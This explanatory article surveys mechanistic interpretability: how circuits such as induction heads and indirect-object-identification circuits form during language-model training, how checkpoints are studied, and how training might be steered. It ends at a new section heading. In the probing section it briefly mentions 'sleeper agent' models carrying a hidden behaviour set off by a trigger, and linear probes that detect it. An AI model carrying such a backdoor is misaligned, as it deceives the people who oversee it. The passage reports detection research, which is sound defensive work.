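# How training builds circuits in language models, and how finely training can be steered

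## What a circuit is, and how it is followed through training

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on its parameters, billions of numbers that an automatic procedure sets during training. Engineers choose the procedure, the architecture and the data, but they do not write the routines that the finished network uses to copy a name from earlier in a paragraph or produce the name of a capital city. Those routines form during training. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for such routines and tries to work out how they operate. Some of its researchers now study when a given routine appears during training, what in the data or the procedure makes it appear, and whether a developer can influence the result.

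### One step of training

Training repeats a short cycle, often hundreds of thousands of times. The training program draws a batch of text, runs the model on it, and measures the loss by comparing each prediction with the token that came next. The loss for a single token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This is close to 0 when p is close to 1, about 0.7 when p = 0.5, and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. The program averages the loss over the batch and then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly.

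An optimiser turns the gradient into a change of the parameters. The plainest rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts a small multiple of the gradient g:

θ_new = θ_old − η g

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Adam, long the standard choice for language models, also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. It uses these to scale the step separately for each parameter. The same batch can therefore move the parameters in somewhat different directions under different optimisers.

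Pretraining repeats this cycle over a general corpus, which can now contain up to trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and either continues on narrower data, such as example conversations, or replaces the next-token loss with a reward for good answers.

No part of the training cycle refers to a mechanism. A mechanism such as a stored fact or a tendency to copy grows stronger only because the parameters behind it happened to lower the loss. Anyone who wants a particular mechanism has to work indirectly, by changing the batch, the computation the model runs on it, the loss, the gradient or the update rule.

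### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something back, first from its attention heads and then from a block of another kind, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP:

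h′ = h + Attn(h), then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Since components only add to the stream, its value at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything earlier components wrote. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of the field, describes this as central to reverse-engineering transformers, because it lets researchers split the computation into contributions from individual components.

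An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at each position it can attend to. Each of those positions gets a weight, which is larger the better its key matches the query (the weights are a softmax over the products q·k/√d, where d is the head's width). The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at the current position. An MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector there into a much wider layer of units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down. Heads mostly route information and MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts, but there are many exceptions.

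### Features and circuits

In a much simplified account, a model might complete the prompt "The capital of France is" as follows. At the token "France", the residual stream contains a component, along a particular direction, that is present whenever the text concerns France. An attention head copies that component to the last position. An MLP at that position responds to the combination of France and capital city, and writes a direction that raises the probability of "Paris".

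The France direction is a feature. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, usually a direction, that predicts the presence of a concept and affects how the model acts on it. The effect matters because many patterns correlate with France without affecting what the model does. The head, the MLP and the connections between them form a circuit, which is a subgraph of the model's computation whose parts jointly produce some behaviour. Researchers draw circuits at several scales, using whole heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or features as the nodes.

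The easiest way to start testing the story about Paris is with a probe, a small classifier fitted to the model's activations. Researchers collect the residual stream at the last position for prompts about many countries and train the probe to name the country. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, though later layers may not use it. A flexible enough probe can also find a property in noise, so careful studies prefer linear probes and train one on random labels for comparison. For some purposes, it is enough that a probe can read the information. Barez and colleagues cite work on "sleeper agent" models, which contain a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Linear probes on these models' activations separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99% (where 50% is guessing), although the probes had never been shown the trigger.

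Ablation goes further by removing a component. Researchers set its output to zero, or to its average, and check how the model's answers change. If the model stops answering capital-city questions correctly without the head, it needed the head for them. If the answers stay correct, the head may still normally contribute, since a second pathway may have taken over. Damage can also mislead, because some components matter for almost every task.

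*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured how serious that last problem is. The study extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models of two to four billion parameters, keeping the top 10% of nodes for each example. When the nodes were heads and MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit consisted of components that recurred in at least half of the task's examples. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. With a second extraction method, the gap was 5.4 points. When the nodes were individual neurons, removing a circuit harmed its own task far more than other tasks, but a median of only 3.9% of an example's circuit recurred across the task.

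The two extraction methods also produced different circuits for the same task. Their component-level circuits overlapped by 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared parts) to 1 (identical), while the circuits that one of the methods found for two *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. "The circuit for addition" therefore clearly depends partly on the extraction method, though I would not conclude from this that circuits are fictions.

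Activation patching swaps a component's activity instead of deleting it. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", then rerun the French prompt with the head's output replaced by its output from the Italian one. The effect is

s = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M is some score for the answer, such as the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome". If the answer shifts towards Rome, the head carries the identity of the country. Patching everything *outside* a proposed circuit tests whether the circuit suffices by itself. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

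Probing and patching both require a researcher to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of concepts. It is a second, small network that re-describes an activation h as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z holds the strength of each dictionary entry and D(z) is the reconstruction. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. Someone, or another model, then reads the passages on which an entry is active and gives it a label such as "France". The method can turn up features that nobody thought to test for. But the reconstruction always loses something, a label is only a guess until an intervention confirms it, and the usual summary scores are a weak guide, because autoencoders fitted to transformers with random, untrained weights can do well on them too.

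### The dispute over neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed hard to interpret. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The favoured explanation has been superposition, in which a network has more features than neurons and so stores them along overlapping directions. But an Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, describes three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to one another but do not line up with the neurons.

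On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an essay that the field had misread its evidence. A famous neuron in an early image model fired for cat faces and for the fronts of cars; Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. One neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself". In passages quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. For the older GPT-2 XL, the figure was about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata's 2023 project had interpreted 1.7% of that whole model.

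The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as thezvi points out, and the results depend heavily on what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines this too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Nanda also doubts that a neuron's readable main meaning is its complete meaning, since the neuron may do something quite different in combination with others. Cammarata calls the language-model audit preliminary.

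Li and Subramani found that the neurons that matter change from one addition problem to the next. So even if nearly every neuron has one job, a dictionary of neurons would not by itself explain how the model does addition.

### Why the finished model is not enough

All these tests apply to a model at one moment. To follow a mechanism through training, researchers repeat them on checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Most companies keep their checkpoints private. The best-known exceptions are Pythia and OLMo, families of open models released with their intermediate checkpoints and training data. Outsiders can use these to study when something changed and what data the model had been trained on by then.

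Much of this history is not visible in the finished model. Barez and colleagues describe cases where an algorithm persists while the components that implement it change, and others where a structure forms, is used for a time and disappears. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, can later change function. Someone who examines only the last checkpoint may assume that a component always had a role it took over late in training, or miss the component that had the role before it. Ablating a head at the end of training shows whether the model needs it for an ability now, but not whether the head's formation gave the model that ability.

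Studying a circuit across checkpoints adds two difficulties. The first is that ablation cannot show which components an ability depends on before the model has that ability. Li and Subramani tracked OLMo-2-1B through pretraining and found that the reuse of components across examples peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. They could say little about whether those early components were necessary, because the model's accuracy was near chance for most of the run. The second difficulty is that internal directions drift, so a probe or autoencoder fitted at one checkpoint works less well at another. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several checkpoints at once, are meant to address this drift.

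A series of checkpoints records how a model changed, but not why. To find the cause of a change, researchers fork the run by starting several continuations from the same checkpoint, altering one factor, and comparing the results. In one experiment described by Barez and colleagues, continuations that differed only in the random noise of SGD could reach quite different solutions if they split early, but tended to reach solutions joined by a straight path of low loss if they split later. Other work found that degraded data left permanent deficits when it was used early in training, but not when it was used later. Both findings suggest that some outcomes become harder to change as training proceeds, though neither establishes when this happens for a particular circuit.

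### What it means to steer training

A developer may only want to change a model's overall behaviour, and one way to do that is to remove a subject from the training data. The survey describes 6.9-billion-parameter models whose developers filtered out stand-ins for biohazardous knowledge. The models did not acquire that knowledge. Developers can largely tell whether such an intervention worked by testing the model's answers, without identifying any circuit.

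Changing *when* a mechanism forms is a narrower aim. Two runs, one with the intervention and one without, may finish with the same recall circuit and the same score on capital cities, even if the circuit formed much earlier in one of them. Researchers can detect that difference only by comparing checkpoints from both runs.

Choosing which mechanism forms is harder still. A model that reads a passage about France and then names its capital might copy the answer from the passage or recall it from its parameters. As long as the passages are accurate, both mechanisms give the same answer, so training does little to favour either. They give different answers when the passage names the wrong capital. A developer who wants one mechanism has to make it form instead of the other, then show that it did, using internal tests and inputs on which the two disagree. Fine-grained steering here means controlling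 when a mechanism forms or which one forms, and a change in average behaviour is not enough to establish either.

Barez and colleagues set out what a working system for this would do during a run:

1. Monitor a chosen quantity at successive checkpoints, either a measure of one ability or a measure of the model's internals.
2. Set an acceptable range for it in advance, along with the response if it leaves that range.
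3. Intervene when it does, for instance by changing the data mixture, altering the architecture, or going back to an earlier checkpoint and resuming under new settings.
4. Re-evaluate the model, and keep checking that the unwanted ability does not return as training continues.

The last step is easy to underrate. In one study the survey cites, deleting some people's personal information from the training data could make the model memorise more of what remained. A check of only the deleted records would have missed this side effect.

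The survey finds examples of every step in work on fine-tuning, but no published system that runs the whole loop at scale. The first step is part of the problem, because nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour is retrospective. Researchers study a finished mechanism, derive a measure from it, and apply that measure to checkpoints saved earlier in training, but a developer in the middle of a run has no finished mechanism to study.

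## Induction heads: how they form and what sets the date

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a passage mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely. No mechanism that appears during training has been studied more closely. Nearly every transformer with at least two layers forms induction heads early in training, so researchers can train small models dozens of times to see what makes the heads form earlier or later.

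### How two heads complete a repeated pair

Take the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token. The last token, B, has occurred before, and C followed it. Two heads in different layers turn that fact into a prediction:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. At C, the stream now holds both "this is C" and "the token before was B".
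2. In the later layer, the induction head builds its query at the last position from the current token, B. It builds its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at C amounts to "preceded by B". Query and key match, and most of the head's attention goes to C.
3. The value at that position comes from the token itself. The head copies C into the stream at the last position, which raises the probability of C as the next token.

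The procedure works for any A, B and C, including combinations that never occurred in the training data. It normally needs two layers, because the stream at C contains no information about B until a head in an earlier layer writes it there.

Real induction heads are messier than the simple description. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs that GPT-2 gets the same result in another way. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and a later head attends to the token after it. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of the AI safety group Redwood Research described replacing the attention patterns of real heads with idealised ones. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token reversed 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. For the induction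 head, a simple matching rule reversed only about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row reversed another 10%.

Because the wiring varies, researchers identify induction heads by what they do. They give the model n random tokens, often 50, followed by the same n tokens again, and compute the prefix-matching score:

score = (1/n) Σ A(n+i → i+1), summed over i = 1 to n

A(p → q) is the share of the head's attention at position p that goes to position q. A score of 1 means that, throughout the second copy, the head attends only to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Because the tokens are random, the model can't use knowledge of the language to guess what comes next. The score measures matching but not copying, so Olsson and colleagues also required an induction head to raise the probability of the token it attends to.

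### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions using earlier parts of the same text, without changing its parameters. They measured it as the loss at the 50th token of a passage minus the loss at the 500th. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

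This difference stayed below 0.15, then rose abruptly to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for the large models was within the first 1–2% of training. The difference barely changed afterwards and ended up almost the same in tiny models as in the largest. In the same window, prefix-matching scores jumped, and the training loss, which otherwise fell at a steadily slowing rate, had a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-head circuit, did not go through it.

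Things that happen together need not cause one another, so the researchers changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, each head can blend the key at position j with the key before it:

k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Training sets the number α separately for each head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. In A B C A B, the key at C now contains some of B's key, so a single head can match on B and still copy C. With smeared keys, one-layer models acquired the in-context improvement, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. Because the change supplies only one step of the circuit, this result is much better evidence than the coincidence of dates. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) later proposed an architecture on the same principle that blends neighbouring values as well as keys.

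Ablations of small models supported the same account. In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of the measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their full-scale models, and they rated their evidence that induction heads produce most of the in-context learning in those models as only correlational.

### Why the change is abrupt

Induction heads form suddenly, even though training changes the parameters a little at a time. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated why, using a task simple enough to analyse in detail. Each training sequence showed a two-layer, attention-only transformer two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a new example of one of those characters to label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model could succeed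 only by copying from the context. Its accuracy first plateaued at 50%, as it guessed between the two labels in the sequence. Then its loss dropped sharply and its accuracy reached 99.99%.

The researchers then repeated the training with parts of the circuit clamped. From the first step, they replaced the activity of those parts with what a finished circuit would produce, and let the rest learn. To keep the circuit simple, they left only one head active in the second layer.

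| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | A much sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
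| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

The sudden drop appears whenever at least two of the three parts have to develop together, and it mostly disappears when only one remains to be learned. Earlier accounts focused on the previous-token head and matching, and treated copying as easy. In these experiments, copying was a third component that could delay the other two.

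A toy model shows why this produces a plateau. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose that the output depends on their product, which should equal 1. (Singh and colleagues used vectors; single numbers are enough to see the point.) The loss is

L = ½ (1 − abc)²

and gradient descent changes a at the rate (1 − abc) × bc. While b and c are close to 0, a hardly moves, and the same holds for each of the others. As all three creep upward, each makes the others grow faster, and the loss suddenly falls. If b and c are clamped at 1, the rate for a is simply 1 − a, which gives a smooth approach with no plateau.

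Clamping also showed which part of the circuit each change in the data delayed. With more kinds of character, the phase change came later because matching took longer to learn, while copying was unaffected. With more labels, it came later because copying took longer. Singh and colleagues suggest that a language model with a larger vocabulary might form induction heads later for the same reason, though they did not train one to test this.

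Having more second-layer heads than the finished model needed also made the phase change come earlier. With all eight active, every one of them developed some induction behaviour. Accuracy stayed at about 98% whether the strongest head was removed or was the only one kept. Each head could learn the task by itself, but the phase change then came later.

These results all come from a task that the model could not solve without copying. Many other abilities also help a language model predict ordinary text, and it may be improving at those while its induction circuit is still on the plateau.

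### A formula for the date

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025; ICML 2026), Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on ordinary text, a billion tokens of English web pages. Most of the models had two layers and 50 million parameters; others had 125 or 350 million. They varied the batch size B (sequences per update) from 4 to 512 and the context size C (tokens per sequence) from 4 to 2,048. For each run, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head over training and fitted three straight segments to the curve (flat, rising, then flat again). They took the start of the rising segment as the formation date.

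No heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. To the remaining runs Aoyama and colleagues added six finished Pythia models, for a total of 35, and fitted the number of updates U before formation:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. Two examples show how the formula behaves:

- With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the denominator is 2.79 × 73.5, or about 205, and U is about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the heads start to form after about 46 million tokens.
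- With B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, as in Pythia, the denominator is 13.0 × 113, or about 1,470, and U is about 390 updates. Each update now covers 2.1 million tokens, so the date is about 0.8 billion tokens.

The larger run needs a seventh of the updates but 18 times the text. This follows from the exponents, which are both smaller than 1. Multiplying U by the B × C tokens in each update gives

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

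for the number of tokens. Doubling the batch therefore cuts the updates by about 23% and raises the tokens by about 55%. Aoyama and colleagues read this as a matter of quality: an update that averages over more text is a better one, but not twice as good for twice the text.

Predicted and observed token counts correlate at r = .986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, since both counts include the known product B × C, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. A stricter check fitted the formula to 28 of the models and used it to predict the other seven. Over five such splits, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in updates, which is very good for a rule with two inputs. The exponents are less certain than their two decimal places imply. When the researchers trained six of the configurations with three random seeds each, the exponent for batch size averaged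 0.47 instead of 0.37. In those runs, the configuration in the first example took about 3,200 updates, compared with the predicted 2,800.

Model size made no detectable difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. When the researchers added it to the regression, its coefficient was −0.003, with a p-value of .97. But every model above 350 million parameters was a Pythia model, and all of those had the same batch size and context size. The models that Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves all had the same peak learning rate, so the formula can't predict what a different learning rate would do.

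Early formation is not a goal in itself, since it does not guarantee a low final loss. With context size and total tokens fixed, raising the batch size from 4 to 64 made induction heads form earlier and lowered the final loss. Raising it further barely changed when they formed and made the final loss worse, presumably because the run then had too few updates.

### What repetition changes

A longer context puts more tokens in each update and more repeated bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) in each sequence. To separate these effects, Aoyama and colleagues fixed the batch and context sizes and varied the share of text stretches containing at least one repeated bigram from 30% to 100%. At 30%, no induction head formed. From 40% upward, more repetition made the prefix-matching score climb more steeply once it began to rise, but had no significant effect on when the rise began. Batch size affected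 when the rise began but not how steep it was, and context size affected both.

The slope result is firmer than the date result, because with only seven repetition rates to compare, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect on the date. *Patterning* (2026) provides some evidence of such an effect, reporting that the heads formed sooner when the tokens that induction predicts were given more weight. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the samples that most influence these heads are spread evenly over training, so the heads can form abruptly without a sudden supply of special text.

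How much repetition is enough? Aoyama and colleagues split the question into two quantities, which their own ten-token example makes clear:

A B C D E F A B E F

The last four of the ten tokens have occurred before, so the *frequency* is 0.4. Two of those four have the same successor as last time (A is again followed by B, and E by F), so the *reliability* is 2/4, or 0.5. Frequency measures how often an induction head can act, and reliability measures how often its prediction would then be right.

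The researchers generated 64-token sequences from the bigram statistics of web pages, set the frequency and reliability in the second half of each, and trained 60 models on them. Reliability affected the final prefix-matching score more than twice as strongly as frequency. No head formed at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, but one did when the values were swapped, even though 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. That makes sense, because at a reliability of 0.1, copying predicts the wrong token nine times out of ten.

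The fitted boundary is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

The curve marks the point where the fitted score reaches one half. This requires a reliability of about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and about 0.22 at a frequency of 0.4. Weaker heads can form somewhat below the curve, as happened at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3.

This curve doesn't work as a threshold for real text. Models trained on 64-token stretches of the web pages that Aoyama and colleagues used formed induction heads, even though the average frequency in those stretches is 0.17 and the average reliability only 0.07, far below the boundary. One likely reason is that real repetition is uneven. The standard deviation of reliability across stretches exceeds its mean, whereas the generated text had the same target rates everywhere.

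Repetition was not enough either. In a further experiment, the researchers set the statistics of an artificial language. When each token in the underlying language had no influence on the next, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, though other measures did show some copying. Close to the boundary, heads formed only when the language also had groups of similar words and a few very common words among many rare ones, as natural languages do.

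### Why published dates disagree

Papers report induction heads forming anywhere from tens of millions to several billion tokens into training. Much of this spread comes from differences in the size of the updates. The dates in the two worked examples above differ 18-fold, though the mechanism is the same.

Researchers also define the date differently. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) uses the first saved checkpoint at which the score passes a threshold, which gives 64 million tokens for its small GPT-2 models and 2 billion for Pythia. The formula gives 0.8 billion for Pythia, but it estimates when the rise begins. The score crosses the threshold later, and the date is then rounded up to the next saved checkpoint.

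Olsson and colleagues' dates are harder to reconcile with the formula. Their small models went through the phase change at 1 to 3 billion tokens, with contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update, which implies a batch of roughly 128 sequences. The formula predicts about 0.37 billion tokens for those settings. They saved the small models every 50 steps, but saved their full-scale models only each time the number of steps doubled, so the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens for the full-scale models is coarse. The formula may fail for contexts this long, since its data only covered contexts up to 2,048 tokens. Aoyama and colleagues noticed that very long contexts seemed to delay formation in some of their runs, and suggested that a head then has more wrong positions to rule out. Olsson and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens,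 which could have slowed formation. Nobody has tested either explanation on those models.

### What induction heads do not explain

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as falling loss over a long passage, but most people use the term for a model's ability to see a few examples of a task in its prompt, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and continue correctly. Copying cannot produce "Cairo" here, because the word does not occur in the prompt.

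Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so the examples no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts for that task, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by this measure barely overlapped with the top 2% by induction score, and in seven of the models they did not overlap at all.

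However, the two scores correlate, which made earlier ablation studies misleading. Removing induction heads does lower accuracy on such prompts, called few-shot accuracy. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the heads that also had high function-vector scores, removing the remaining induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as much damage as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. So the 2022 result holds for what it measured but does not extend to learning a task from examples.

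Induction heads might still be a necessary stage. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared only at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction, and conjectured that induction helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Consistent with such changes of role, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about a billion parameters and found that the set of induction heads keeps changing. In one model, the two heads that were strongest at formation had lost nearly all their induction behaviour by the end of training.

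Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the conjecture by removing most of the reward for induction. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 41.7 billion tokens but excluded from the loss the 31.7% of tokens that completed a bigram from earlier in the context. By step 5,000, this model continued repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control run that excluded the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5%, so the choice of tokens caused the drop. Excluding the repeated bigrams also removed the abrupt change in the loss.

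The altered model kept its few-shot ability. On 34 tasks that require an answer of the "Cairo" kind, it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Without the prompts whose examples happened to contain the right answer, the altered model did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%, and the two models began to improve at about the same point in training. Function-vector heads also formed in the altered model.

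These accuracies are low, and the main comparison uses one training run of each kind. The altered model also kept some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so a little induction could still be enough to get function-vector heads started. Şahin and colleagues have still shown that few-shot learning can develop without the phase change.

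## Circuits and features across the checkpoints of open models

Most of what researchers know about how induction heads form comes from small models trained for that purpose. Released checkpoints let them study other mechanisms in models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Few outside researchers can afford to repeat a run of that size with one factor changed, so they mostly compare checkpoints, or edit one and see how its answers change.

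### Heads and tasks in Pythia

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows four simple tasks through the training of the Pythia models. All Pythia models train on the same 300 billion tokens, in batches of 2.1 million tokens. The researchers tested behaviour in models with up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in five model sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

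Two of the tasks depend heavily on attention heads. In indirect object identification (IOI), the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In Greater-Than, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should favour endings above 32. The other two tasks, pronoun gender and subject-verb agreement, depend mostly on MLPs.

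At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much every connection between components mattered to a task. They kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when they fed all the others activity from a corrupted prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. They then scored the heads in each circuit for induction and for three other behaviours:

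- Successor heads raise the next item in an ordered series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday".
- Copy-suppression heads lower a token that occurred earlier in the text and that other components already favour.
- Name-mover heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the Greater-Than ability followed immediately. Successor heads appeared at about the same time. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model's first success at IOI. Copy-suppression heads appeared in the same window, though their speed varied more. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On IOI, the models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion improved about as slowly as the one with 160 million.

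The agreement across model sizes is partly expected, because all Pythia models train on the same data in batches of the same size, and the formula for induction heads in the previous section depends on batch and context size, with no detectable effect of model size. The dates are also coarse. After step 1,000, Pythia's public checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so two heads that formed a billion tokens apart can easily first appear in the same checkpoint.

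Individual heads did not keep their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover at 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its role near the end of training, just as another head took it on. The model's performance on the tasks held up throughout.

To test whether the model still solved IOI in the same way, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the finished circuit:

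1. At the second "John", induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. In the larger models, duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token, contribute to this step.
2. A further group, the S-inhibition heads, carries that information to the last position and turns the name movers' attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary", and copy-suppression heads lower "John".

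For each step, they removed the heads that carried it out and divided the effect on the answer by the effect of removing every component that could have acted at that point. These ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed stable from the circuit's formation to the end of training, with no sudden shift when a head changed roles, so the procedure stayed the same even when different heads carried it out. Larger models had larger circuits, and the set of components in them changed less.

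This evidence that the procedure is stable comes from one task in one model family, and only from after the circuit had formed. Tigges and colleagues think the results may well differ for harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution.

### A stretch of training below chance

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that Pythia models get worse at IOI just before the circuit matures, then improve. In the model with 160 million parameters, accuracy in choosing between the two names starts near 50%, falls to 31.7% at step 2,000 (about 4 billion tokens), and later rises to nearly 100%. The models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters show the same dip. In the smallest model, the loss on ordinary text keeps falling meanwhile, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so a developer who watched only the loss would miss the dip.

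Dahiya and Blondin measured the model's preference as a difference of logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

At the lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model had an average LD of −0.753, which makes "John" roughly twice as probable as "Mary". By the end of training, the average was +3.790.

Their explanation is that the heads that copy the repeated name develop first, and the head that does most to suppress that name develops later. To test the first half of this explanation, they used one set of prompts to pick out heads that seemed to do harm. Then, on prompts with new names and sentence patterns, they replaced those heads' output at the last position with its average over prompts in which no name was repeated. LD rose in all four models they tested, by between 0.18 and 0.80. When they changed only the name that these heads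 read at the first "John", the heads' contribution shifted to the new name. This is good evidence that the heads copy a particular name rather than raising the wrong answer for some less specific reason.

For the second half, they found the head that contributes most to the correct preference in the finished 160-million-parameter model and traced it backwards. At step 2,000, it gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". A thousand steps later, it gave 85%. They then copied the head's finished parameters into the model from step 2,000 and changed nothing else. LD moved from −0.753 to +0.849, which is

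(0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753) = 35%

of the distance to its final value. The same transplant covered 68% of the distance in the 410-million-parameter model and about 40% in the largest of the three. One head's training was thus enough to reverse the average preference, but it was not the whole recovery. With that head's contribution replaced by an average in the finished models, accuracy was still 78%, 90% and 99%, so other components must also favour the right name.

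In the induction-head experiments described in the previous section, an incomplete circuit was useless and produced a plateau, but an incomplete IOI circuit produces wrong answers because its copying half works without its suppressing half.

Outside Pythia, the evidence is weaker. In two GPT-2 models and in OLMo-1B, information about the repeated name is harmful early in training and helpful later, but the early effect in OLMo is tiny. Overwriting the state at the second "John" raised LD by 0.045 early in training and lowered it by 5.1 at the end. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying comes first. Suppression may only become useful once copying exists, or the order may come from the data. Distinguishing these explanations would require changing training to delay the copying heads, which is impossible with saved checkpoints alone.

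### Attention sinks spread later

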